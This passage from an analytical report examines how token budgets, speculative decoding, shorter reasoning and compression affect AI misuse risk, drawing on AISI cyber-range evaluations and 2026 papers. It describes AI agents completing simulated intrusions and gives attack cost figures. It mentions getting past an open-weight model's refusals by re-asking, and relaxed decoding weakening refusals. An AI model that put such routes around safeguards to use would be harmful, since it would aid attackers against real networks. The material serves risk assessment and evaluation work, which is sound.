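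The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task (in expert working time) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

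The 14-hour figure is less certain than it looks because it exceeds the length of any task the models attempted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lists the longest task in the suite at 12 hours. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

Those six tasks also provide some evidence against the claim that small token budgets hide ability. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The low limit hid almost none of these models' ability on the six tasks, because they had become efficient enough to finish within it. AISI kept the limit so that it could compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the scores understate what models can do. That is a reasonable way to track progress, but it would be a mistake to use the same scores to decide whether a model is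 safe to release.

### Why newer models gain more

The mid-2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, two of them from AISI's earlier cyber work. The other five test programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. On these, the researchers gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. In one version, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

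They then divided the improvement from one model generation to the next into reach, reliability and efficiency. A task was within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. Reliability was the share of runs that succeeded on such tasks, and efficiency was the number of tokens a solution took. Newer models did better on all three measures in the hacking tasks. Across the benchmarks as a whole, they improved mainly in reach and reliability, and less consistently in efficiency.

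Newer models gain more from a large token budget partly because they are more reliable. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one, including any recovery from mistakes, with probability 0.95. It finishes the attack 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 0.99 per step, it finishes 72% of the time. A model that is still on course can use extra tokens to work through the later steps, but they are of little use after an unrecoverable mistake at step five.

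Newer models' tendency to gain more from larger token budgets is strong on the hacking tasks, where the rank correlation between a model's release date and the steepness of its curve was 0.94 (1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one). The correlation was 0.60 for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and close to zero for expert knowledge and medicine, so the tendency is well supported for cyberattacks but not for tasks in general. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the models and how much from the scaffold, but the difference between old and new models is probably due to the models, since both used the same type of scaffold.

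This weakens a common argument that techniques for long runs, such as context compaction, pose little risk. A researcher might reasonably conclude this after finding that a technique adds little to last year's models, but the same technique could add much more when used with a model that can keep an attack going.

### What an attack run costs

Some people argue that the need for heavy inference compute is a barrier to attackers. If a dangerous ability only appears after tens of millions of tokens, casual criminals won't pay for it, and the groups that can afford it are mostly states with skilled hackers of their own. Log-linear growth supports this argument, because each step costs more than the last. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining 6.2 steps per tenfold increase in tokens, it would need around 38 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. At the price AISI paid, one such run would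 cost about $32,000.

But AISI's runs were cheap. AISI says that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens on the shorter hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's costs for a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports the costs of those runs.

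| Range | Model | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 a run | Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | About $46 a run | Similar to Opus 4.5 |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 a run | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 for the median run | Solved in every run |
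| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | $429 for the median solve | Solved in every completed run |

Cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular, is useful for comparing such figures. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, so a run that costs $85 and works three times in ten has a cost per success of about $280. Cost per success is very high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens are spent on attempts that have already failed. Irregular and AISI suggest that evaluators use the low point to avoid overspending. An attacker could use it to decide when to abandon a run and start again.

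Whether an attack pays depends on what it earns. lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a simple model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − (cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit)

When the token cost of an attack falls to a few hundred dollars, the attack can be profitable even if there are few victims and each is worth little, so attackers have a reason to pursue targets that used to be too small to be worthwhile. However, an attacker also has to get into the network, avoid arrest and turn stolen data into money, and AISI's figures don't include the cost of any of this.

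They also leave out the effort of getting past safeguards, which AISI had disabled on the models it used for Zero Energy. A criminal using a hosted model might lose many accounts before finishing a run. Open-weight models largely remove that obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer programs, but The Decoder reports that AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones on the ranges, so at that point an attacker had to choose between a weaker model and a stronger one with safeguards.

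On this evidence, the price of tokens doesn't protect a network like those in AISI's tests. Limited ability stopped Opus 4.6, and overcoming it would have taken an enormous budget, if any budget would have been enough. Two months later, Mythos Preview could finish the same range within 100 million tokens. The cost argument is stronger for attacks that need thousands of long runs, and for attackers who have only an older model. Even in those cases the argument may weaken, since prices per token tend to fall.

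Cost may be a bigger problem for evaluators than for attackers. An attacker pays for one target, while an evaluator has to run many tasks several times each to get a reliable estimate. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,500 for a single model. A government institute can afford that, but it would be a lot for academics writing a typical paper on an inference-time technique.

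### Undefended and hardened networks

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier than most real targets because the agent starts with access to the network, there are no active defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. After the first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, still without active defenders.

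Zero Energy partly addresses this objection. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The company encrypts or signs its internal traffic and runs software that blocks suspicious activity on its machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted route for an attacker. The agents had to gain control of the research systems, and did so by testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools.

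Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had earlier had the best result in AISI's comparison on The Last Ones. A good score on an undefended network was therefore a poor guide to performance on a hardened one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its successful runs before they finished.

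Zorz lists several ways Zero Energy was still too easy. No human or AI team was watching for intrusions, and AISI switched off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, whereas most organisations rely on the cloud. However, AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the agents' results.

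Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a benchmark of real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. It still failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the hardest category, "elite". Its successful runs were much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

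The evidence still lacks a test against defenders who respond to the attack, and RAND also calls for one. A long run might be a disadvantage in such a test, because defenders would have 15 hours to notice an agent that spent that long in their network. The low-risk argument would be much stronger if AISI repeated its budget experiment on a range with a security team, and success stopped rising beyond a few million tokens because the team kept catching the agent.

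### What defenders gain

Defenders can buy the same tokens, and at $168 a run, a company could afford to attack a copy of its own network regularly and fix what the agent finds. AISI has tried something similar, using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems. This made its research systems more secure, but AISI found that methods which took more human effort gave more useful results. Extra tokens alone may therefore help a defender less than they help the operator of an attacking agent.

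*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares attack and defence more directly. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, agents succeeded more often as their budgets grew. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a fairly low cost, and spending more brought no meaningful improvement. One defensive benchmark isn't enough to show whether larger budgets favour attackers, but the result is evidence against assuming that defenders gain equally from every increase.

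Defenders can use the best closed models for some months before open-weight models catch up, which gives them a head start, at least over attackers who depend on open-weight models. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly defenders fix the vulnerabilities they find, and a larger token budget doesn't change that speed.

### Whether the results extend to biology

AISI's token-budget studies don't include a biology benchmark, so they don't show how larger budgets affect tasks such as planning or troubleshooting laboratory work. The closest benchmark they include is HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors. Every model reached its plateau on HealthBench within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit to 10 million, more than 600 times as much, the average score rose by only 0.3 points. A tenfold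 increase added almost 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, but that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, so biology should respond to extra compute more like medicine than like hacking wherever the only real check is an experiment. But McFadyen and colleagues mention that the HealthBench result may also be because the models lacked the knowledge, the automatic grader could not recognise better answers, or the scaffold did not suit the task.

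The flat curve also applies only to longer runs. When the researchers split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the HealthBench score rose from 50% to 78%. The models could often produce a better answer, but the grader had to pick it out. In the version without feedback, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A novice asking about a laboratory procedure has no grader and might well end up with the worse answer.

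In OpenAI's biochemistry results for GPT-5.5, the Pro setting added about seven points, which suggests that extra inference can help with some biological questions. But the results compare only two settings, and the test covers only general skills. A result comparable to AISI's would require testing the same model on realistic biology tasks with, say, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens. The model should get no feedback, and the score should depend on its final answer, since that is the one a user would take into the laboratory.

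## Speculative decoding: faster text with unchanged output

Speculative decoding lets a model write the same text faster. The case for low misuse risk is stronger here than for most other inference-time techniques, because a short proof shows that the standard version leaves the model's output unchanged. But the proof doesn't apply to some methods that are also called speculative decoding, and it doesn't address how much text someone can produce per hour or per dollar.

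### Draft, check and redraw

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. On each run, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. When it serves a single user, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the chip's computing power sits idle. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used the idle capacity to check several guessed tokens at once. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed essentially the same method independently. It works in rounds:

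1. A small, cheap draft model writes the next few tokens, say four.
2. The full model processes all four in one run and calculates the probability with which it would have written each of them. It also calculates the probabilities for the token after them.
3. Software goes through the draft from left to right. If the full model gives a token probability p and the draft model gave it probability q, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). It therefore always accepts a token that the full model rates at least as likely as the draft model did, and sometimes rejects one that the draft model overrated.
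4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If it accepts all four tokens, it draws a fifth directly from the full model's probabilities.

Each round runs the full model once and produces one to five tokens. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, the full model ran nine times to produce a sentence of 38 tokens. They made T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights, two to three times as fast, and Chen and colleagues made Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, 2 to 2.5 times as fast.

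### Why the output stays the same

A token x can appear in two ways. Either the draft model proposes x and the software accepts it, or the software rejects the draft model's proposal and draws x as the replacement. The first has probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

For the second, the overall chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q), which equals the sum of the positive parts of p − q. The software divides by this same sum when it rescales the replacement probabilities, so the two cancel and leave max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two gives

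min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

which is the full model's own probability for x.

For example, suppose there are two tokens, A and B. The full model gives them probabilities p = (0.7, 0.3) and the draft model gives them q = (0.5, 0.5). The draft model proposes A half the time, and the software always accepts it, which contributes 0.5 to A's final probability. It proposes B the other half, and the software accepts it with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which contributes 0.3 to B's. The software rejects the proposal the remaining 0.2 of the time. The positive part of p − q is (0.2, 0), so the replacement is always A. The final probabilities are 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the same as the full model's.

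The same argument applies at every later position, given the text so far, so whole answers keep their probabilities too, as *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) explains. Chen and colleagues add that the result holds only "within hardware numerics", because computers round numbers. Rounding can change which token is chosen, and with it the rest of the answer, but there is no reason to expect this to favour harmful answers.

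Speculative decoding does not make any answer to any prompt more likely, including harmful ones. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time will still refuse it 99% of the time. This holds even if the draft model has no refusal training, because the software corrects for whatever it proposes. A poor draft model only makes the process slower. Unchanged output probabilities are a much better reason to carry over safety results than unchanged weights, because Pro settings and scaffolds can change the output while leaving the weights alone.

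### Variants that give up exactness

The exact method often rejects tokens that would have worked just as well, so some developers loosen the acceptance rule to gain speed. Leviathan and colleagues suggested one way to do this, called lenience, in which the software multiplies q by a number l between 0 and 1 before comparing it with p. No token can then become more than 1/l times as likely as under the exact method. With l = 0.1, the speedup on a translation task rose from 2.5 times to 5 times. But at that setting, the probability of a first word that leads into a harmful answer could rise from 1% to as much as 10%. In the example with A and B, setting l to 0.5 makes the software accept every draft, so the output follows the draft model's probabilities of (0.5, 0.5).

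*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) sorts the looser methods into two groups. The first, which includes lenience, in effect blends the two models' probabilities, sometimes using a trained judge to decide which drafts to accept. The second, which includes Medusa's "typical acceptance" and SpecCascade, accepts any draft token that the full model rates as plausible enough. SpecCascade's accuracy was 0.38 percentage points below the exact baseline on school mathematics and 6.67 points below it on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, so an easy test can hide the change in output.

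Practical systems use relaxed rules too. According to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software has an option that accepts a draft token if its probability is above a set fraction of the top token's. The system in *Hibana* (2026) has a fast setting that relaxes the rule for draft tokens among the full model's top two choices. This setting accepted 26 to 43% more tokens per check, with no clear loss of accuracy. But accuracy is a poor guide to safety here, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* that relaxed variants weaken refusals far more than they lower ordinary accuracy, while the exact version stays close to the full model.

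### Two papers on self-speculation

In self-speculative decoding, a model drafts for itself. Two 2026 papers on such methods treat misuse very differently.

*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) presents SSR, a method for models that reason before they answer. After 500 tokens of reasoning, the software starts a copy of the request that answers immediately while the original keeps reasoning. When the reasoning ends, the software checks the early answer against the probabilities the model now gives and keeps the part that passes. In the NeurIPS checklist, Valluri and colleagues write that the work "has low risk of misuse, as it is an inference-time optimization".

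That reason is too broad, because parallel sampling could also count as an inference-time optimization, and it can greatly raise a model's chance of success. Exactness would be a better reason, but SSR's main version is not exact. After the first check, it reuses later passages of the early answer through suffix decoding, which accepts a token if it matches the model's most likely choice. Valluri and colleagues describe this as approximate. They ran the models at a setting that sometimes selects less likely tokens, so accepting a token whenever it matches the top choice changes the output probabilities.

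Their pseudocode also lacks the corrected redraw. After a rejection, the model continues from its ordinary probabilities. They also describe this method as an approximate variant. In the example with A and B, it would split the rejected 0.2 between the tokens 7 to 3, giving (0.64, 0.36) instead of (0.7, 0.3).

The speedup comes mainly from suffix decoding, the approximate part of the method. On a test of writing longer programs, a Gemma 4 model finished 24.1% sooner with the full method, but only 7.9% sooner with suffix decoding removed. Suffix decoding alone was as fast as the full method. None of this shows that SSR makes a model more dangerous. If a model's most likely next token begins a refusal, suffix decoding could even make the refusal more likely. Valluri and colleagues could test this by comparing refusal rates on a set of harmful requests with and without SSR.

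*SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) uses the last two layers of a 28-layer model to draft tokens and the whole model to check them. The whole model always chooses its most likely token, and the software accepts a draft token only if it matches that token. The output is therefore the same as what the whole model would have written alone.

But SEED requires further training, so it preserves the output of the newly trained model, not the original. The new model scored 57.1% on school mathematics, compared with 56.3% for the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning. The exactness argument applies to speeding up the new model, not to the training that produced it.

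Lin and colleagues write that cheaper, faster generation could make it easier to produce spam, phishing messages and disinformation, and to impersonate people. They note that these risks are not unique to SEED, and they want future work to evaluate "whether acceleration changes the scale or detectability of potential misuse". Their statement is more useful than the one about SSR because, once a method is known to be exact, the remaining uncertainty is about scale.

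The word "acceleration" can also cover methods that deliberately change a model's answers. In *AVIS*, Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026) call their method for models that process images "an inference-time acceleration technique" and write that it "does not introduce new model capabilities". AVIS removes redundant parts of an image and takes a majority vote among up to seven answers, using more answers for questions that look hard but solvable. It reduces computation but also raises accuracy, so the argument from unchanged output doesn't apply.

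### More attempts in the same time

Exact speculative decoding doesn't change the chance of success on each attempt, but it allows more attempts in the same time. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and someone running it on their own hardware can try 100 times an hour. Their chance of at least one success in an hour is about 63%. If speculative decoding makes the model 2.5 times as fast, they can try 250 times, and the chance rises to about 92%. They could reach the same 92% without the speedup by running the model for another hour and a half. The speedup therefore matters most to someone who has a deadline or whose costs it also lowers.

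### Why faster is not always cheaper

Lower latency (a shorter wait for an answer) doesn't always mean lower cost, because rejected drafts are wasted work. Suppose the software accepts each draft token with probability α, and each draft has γ tokens. Leviathan and colleagues show that a round then produces an average of

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and drafts of five tokens, this is about 3.7. If drafting takes almost no time, text appears 3.7 times as fast. But the full model has had to process six positions to produce those 3.7 tokens, so it does about 1.63 times as much arithmetic per token as usual. This is also the best case, since *Lossless but Not Free* found that acceptance falls towards the end of a draft. Relaxed variants can have another problem, which *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) calls length inflation. If the output gets longer, the extra tokens use up some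 of the time saved.

The extra arithmetic adds almost no time when one person is waiting for one answer, because the chip had capacity to spare. When an operator runs many requests together, one reading of the weights serves the whole batch, so there is less idle capacity, and checking tokens that the software will reject may slow down other requests. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help where no spare computation is available.

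They measured their speedups with one request at a time, as did Chen and colleagues and Valluri and colleagues. Valluri and colleagues add that SSR saves time by drafting during the reasoning, not by reducing total computation. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much a spammer who keeps a server full would save. Researchers could test Lin and colleagues' concern by measuring messages per dollar on a fully loaded server, with and without speculative decoding. They should also test an existing fast method, since a spammer could already use one.

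### Where speed could limit misuse

Speed matters very little in biology, where the laboratory work takes far longer than writing the protocol. It could more plausibly help spammers, who need text in bulk. SEED's gain was smallest on news summaries, the test most like ordinary prose. On that test, it raised the 4-billion-weight model's speed from 24.0 to 43.3 tokens a second, which would cut the time to write a 400-token phishing email from about 17 seconds to 9. EAGLE-3, an existing speculative method, reached 49.9 tokens a second on the same test, although with a different version of the model. On this evidence, SEED would give spammers little or no advantage over what was already available. Writing is probably not their main difficulty anyway, since they also have to get messages past filters and turn replies into money.

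Cyberattacks can have deadlines, for instance when an attacker has to finish before a company installs a fix or notices the intrusion. But faster decoding doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for scans and other tools. If the model spends half of a 15-hour intrusion writing, doubling its writing speed cuts the total to just over 11 hours. That would help an attacker if defenders tended to respond between 11 and 15 hours after the intrusion began, and make little difference otherwise.

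Speed is most likely to limit misuse in live impersonation, where a long pause on a call may give the caller away. Valluri and colleagues say that reasoning models are too slow for voice assistants, and a scammer using a reasoning model would have the same problem. A speedup matters only if it makes the pauses short enough to seem normal. On the longer programs, SSR cut the average wait from 79 seconds to 60, which is still too long for a phone call. An exact method that cut the wait for a reply from four seconds to one and a half might make the deception work, even though the slower model could have given the same replies.

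## Shorter reasoning and smaller hardware: cost as a barrier to misuse

Speculative decoding saves time but only sometimes money. Other techniques reduce the cost directly, by making a model write less before it answers or by compressing it to run on a cheaper machine. They can make misuse possible for people who previously could not afford to run the model, or to run it often enough to succeed. Researchers who develop these techniques often judge the misuse risk low because the model can't do anything it couldn't do before, but that reasoning doesn't account for the lower cost.

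### How a model comes to write less

One approach is to stop the reasoning early. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) get a provisional answer from the model after each stretch of reasoning and measure its entropy, which is high when several answers look about equally likely and near zero when one dominates. The entropy usually stays high for a while and then drops abruptly. After the drop the answer rarely changes, but the model often keeps writing, and this surplus can exceed 30% of the text.

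A single low reading could be a fluke, so their software keeps a running total. For each entropy reading H, it compares how likely that reading would be after the drop, f₁(H), with how likely it would be before, f₀(H), and updates the total S:

new S = max(0, old S + log(f₁(H) / f₀(H)))

The total rises while the readings look like those that follow a drop, and otherwise falls back towards zero. When the total reaches a chosen threshold, the software ends the reasoning.

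Xu, He and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion weights, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.1%. They report a token saving of 11.1%, although the averages in their results work out nearer 10%. Two rival early-stopping methods lost more accuracy. In one test, the average wait fell from 504 to 419 seconds, including the time spent on the provisional answers. Hard problems left less to cut, because the drop came more than halfway through the reasoning, compared with about a third of the way through on easy problems.

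Training can shorten reasoning much more. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) compare the probability a model assigned to each token it wrote with the average for that answer. They treat stretches of unusually high probability as the core of the reasoning and the rest as redundant. Reinforcement learning then discourages redundant tokens in answers that run too long. This method, TokenProbe, cut the output of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model from 6,252 tokens per answer to 1,476, while accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. A second version, which also rewards core tokens in correct answers, reached 68.3% with 2,313 tokens per answer.

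The comparison somewhat favors the trained models because Zeng and colleagues cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens. On the hardest benchmark, the original model's answers averaged 7,737 tokens, so it probably reached the limit on many problems and might have scored better with a higher one. An unchanged average can also hide a large loss on one kind of task. When they tested a 4-billion-weight model outside mathematics, TokenProbe raised average accuracy by a point, but the score on law-school admission questions fell from 61.7% to 50.4%.

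Training can only go so far. When Zeng and colleagues pushed two small models too hard, the models repeated themselves until they hit the token limit, and accuracy fell to zero. Separately, the researchers capped the output of five large models without retraining them. With the cap below about 4,000 tokens, none of the models solved any problems from the 2025 AIME competition. An attacker working on something difficult would presumably face a similar minimum output length.

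A third approach is to merge two models. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, start with a base model that answers briefly and a version of it that somebody has trained to reason at length. They add part of the difference between the two back to the base model:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (reasoning weights − base weights)

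Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the reasoning model. Yu and colleagues choose a separate λ for each layer and keep more of the reasoning model where they estimate merging would do the most damage. At their balanced setting, a 1.5-billion-weight model wrote 59.7% fewer tokens than the reasoning model and scored slightly higher. They also advertise a reduction of up to 93.1%, but accuracy at that setting falls close to the base model's. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their other results, because it would make the answers shorter than the base model's.

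| Method | New weights? | Model | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | No | Average of three models | About 13,800 to 12,400 | 64.3% to 63.1% |
| TokenProbe training, first version | Yes | Qwen, 8 billion weights | 6,252 to 1,476 | 61.9% to 62.7% |
| Merging, balanced setting | Yes | 1.5 billion weights | 5,276 to 2,126 | 47.3% to 48.8% |

The benchmarks and token limits differ between rows, so the table doesn't show which method is best. In these results, the large savings came from methods that produce a new model, though making one can take little effort. Zeng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen model in about 38 hours on eight high-end chips. Yu and colleagues' calculation for choosing λ takes less than 40 seconds on one such chip for a 7-billion-weight model.

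### Fitting a large model onto a gaming PC

A model also becomes cheaper to use if it runs on a cheaper machine. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights, which take up about 60 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A high-end gaming graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. There have been two standard ways to run the model on such a card. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, the model shrinks to about 15 gigabytes but makes more mistakes. Offloading keeps the full weights in the computer's main memory and copies them to the card as needed, which preserves accuracy but is slow.

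Xu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *HCInfer*, combine the two. The card runs the rounded model, and the main processor calculates a correction at the same time. If W is a table of original weights and Ŵ its rounded version, the correction approximates the rounding error with two much narrower tables, A and B:

W ≈ Ŵ + A × B

HCInfer gives larger corrections to the parts of the model where rounding does the most damage. On three benchmarks, it scored 2.3 to 5.2 percentage points higher than the best quantised version and ran 2.3 to 2.8 times as fast as offloading. With a smaller model and only 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, it ran up to 10.4 times as fast as the full-precision version.

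Each token took about 128 milliseconds in their timing breakdown, so the system writes just under eight tokens a second, enough for a conversation or for tens of thousands of short social media posts a week. The long agent runs that have produced the most worrying results in cybersecurity would be very slow, since a million tokens would take about a day and a half.

### Neutral risk or a lower barrier

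Xu, Zhuge and colleagues answer N/A to the NeurIPS question on safeguards because HCInfer does not change what available models can do. They conclude that it has "a neutral risk impact in this area". They also answer N/A on broader impacts because they foresee no particular effects on society.

Their claim about capability is correct if the comparison is with the full model on an expensive machine. But the owner of one gaming card previously had to choose between a less accurate version and a slower one, and HCInfer offers something better than either. This adds some risk, but probably very little, because the same person could already run a quantised version of the same model with a few points less accuracy.

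*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) similarly argues that a generic efficiency method opens no direct path to harm beyond what the base models can already do. It also lists among the benefits wider access for researchers, educators and organisations with little computing power. These claims are in tension, because a few of the people who gain access may have bad intentions.

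*ExpThink* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, argues in its checklist that misuse risk is low because the work "targets efficiency rather than capability expansion". This is a reasonable description of a project's aim, but the methods often improve both. Xu, He and colleagues used their entropy signal to save tokens in one experiment and to weight answers in a vote in another. With 64 answers per question, one model scored 3.3 points higher with the weighted vote than with an ordinary majority vote.

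Other researchers acknowledge the risk. In their impact statement, Xu, He and colleagues write that greater efficiency "could inadvertently lower the barrier for malicious LLM applications", and give large-scale misinformation as an example. Zeng and colleagues write that their savings "may also lower the cost of misuse" by making automated text generation and persuasion easier to scale. *CASK* (2026), which describes a way to shrink the working memory a model needs for long reasoning, gives the most carefully worded warning, that cheaper inference can "modestly reduce the barrier" to scaling systems that produce harmful content.

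In the merging paper's checklist, the answer on broader impacts is No. The justification calls the dual-use risk "a notable omission" and encourages the authors to add a section about it, which reads like a reviewer's comment that Yu and colleagues did not act on. The criticism is fair. The next answer, on safeguards, is N/A, on the grounds that merging adds no capabilities beyond those of the two original models and needs no safeguards beyond theirs. That assumes the original models' refusal training survives the merge. Yu and colleagues tested only mathematics, so they have no evidence either way. They could get some by running a standard set of harmful requests on all three models.

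Nearly all these statements identify mass-produced text as the danger. That concern fits HCInfer fairly well, but methods that shorten long reasoning save more on tasks that need a lot of reasoning and where attempts often fail, such as searching for an exploitable software flaw. None of these papers includes a test on such a task.

### What $100 buys

Suppose an attacker has $100, each attempt at a task costs $2, and each has an independent 2% chance of success. The attacker can make 50 attempts and has about a 64% chance of at least one success. If a new method halves the tokens per attempt without changing the chance of success, the same money pays for 100 attempts and the chance rises to about 87%. The table repeats the calculation for savings similar to those in these papers and for other values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The calculation assumes that tokens are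 the only cost.

| Fewer tokens | Attempts for $100 | p = 0 | p = 0.02% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 50 | 0% | 1.0% | 64% | 99.5% |
| 11% | 56 | 0% | 1.1% | 68% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 100 | 0% | 2.0% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 76% | 208 | 0% | 4.1% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If the model cannot do the task at all, efficiency changes nothing, because all the attempts fail whether the attacker makes 50 or 208. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the attacker was almost certain to succeed anyway and only spends less. Efficiency matters most between these cases, when an attacker could expect roughly one success within the budget, but even there a saving of 11% makes little difference.

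These figures are on the high side for most real attacks. Part of the $2 might pay for reading files, running tools or checking results, which shorter reasoning doesn't make cheaper. If that part is $1, halving the reasoning lowers the price to $1.50, which buys 66 attempts and a 74% chance of success. Shorter reasoning may also make each attempt less likely to work. In the example with a 50% saving, the attacker still benefits if the success rate per attempt stays above about 1%. A method that looks poor on a benchmark because it loses a quarter of the correct answers could therefore still be worth using for someone who can try many times and recognise a success.

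Doubling the budget to $200 would have had the same effect as halving the tokens. The extra $100 is irrelevant to a state agency or an established criminal group attacking one target. It matters more to people with very little money and to anyone attacking thousands of targets at once.

### Access and performance

Cheaper reasoning should have both of the effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. The access effect is that more people can afford a given ability, and the performance effect is that those who keep spending the same amount get better performance. As an example of the access effect, they report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021.

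To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a new ability, X, and three groups: companies that spend heavily to push the frontier, smaller companies, and individuals or academics with little computing power. The big spenders reach X first. As efficiency improves, the smaller companies reach it, then the individuals and academics. By then, the same improvements have let the big spenders reach a further ability, Y. If X is dangerous, the time available to prepare runs from when the first group reaches it to when the last group does. Pilz and colleagues want the leading developers to use that time to test for dangerous abilities and share what they find.

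Pilz and colleagues focus on training efficiency and assume for simplicity that each group can use only the models it trains itself. This assumption fails for inference, because hardly anyone who runs a language model has trained one. A person with no training budget can download an open-weight model on the day of its release, so the access effect can arrive all at once. Pilz and colleagues recognise this and warn that publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities immediately and irreversibly. Cheaper inference then increases the number of people who can do something useful with the model.

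The access effect otherwise carries over well. AISI's cyber tests allow a rough check of the performance effect. On its simulated company network, each doubling of the token budget took Claude Opus 4.6 about 1.9 steps further through the attack. If token prices halved, someone who could afford 10 million tokens would go from 9.8 steps to about 11.7, and someone who could afford 100 million would go from 16 to about 17.9. Because each doubling adds about the same number of steps, both attackers get further, but the richer one stays about six steps ahead.

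Everyone else can catch up with the leaders once a task reaches what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, the point beyond which a better model is no more useful for that task. A phishing email, for example, only has to fool its reader, and many current models can write one that does. For misuse of that kind, cheaper inference mostly increases the number of people who can do it. Where attackers and defenders compete directly, as when one side tries to find a flaw before the other fixes it, even a small lead can remain valuable.

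### Small models and private machines

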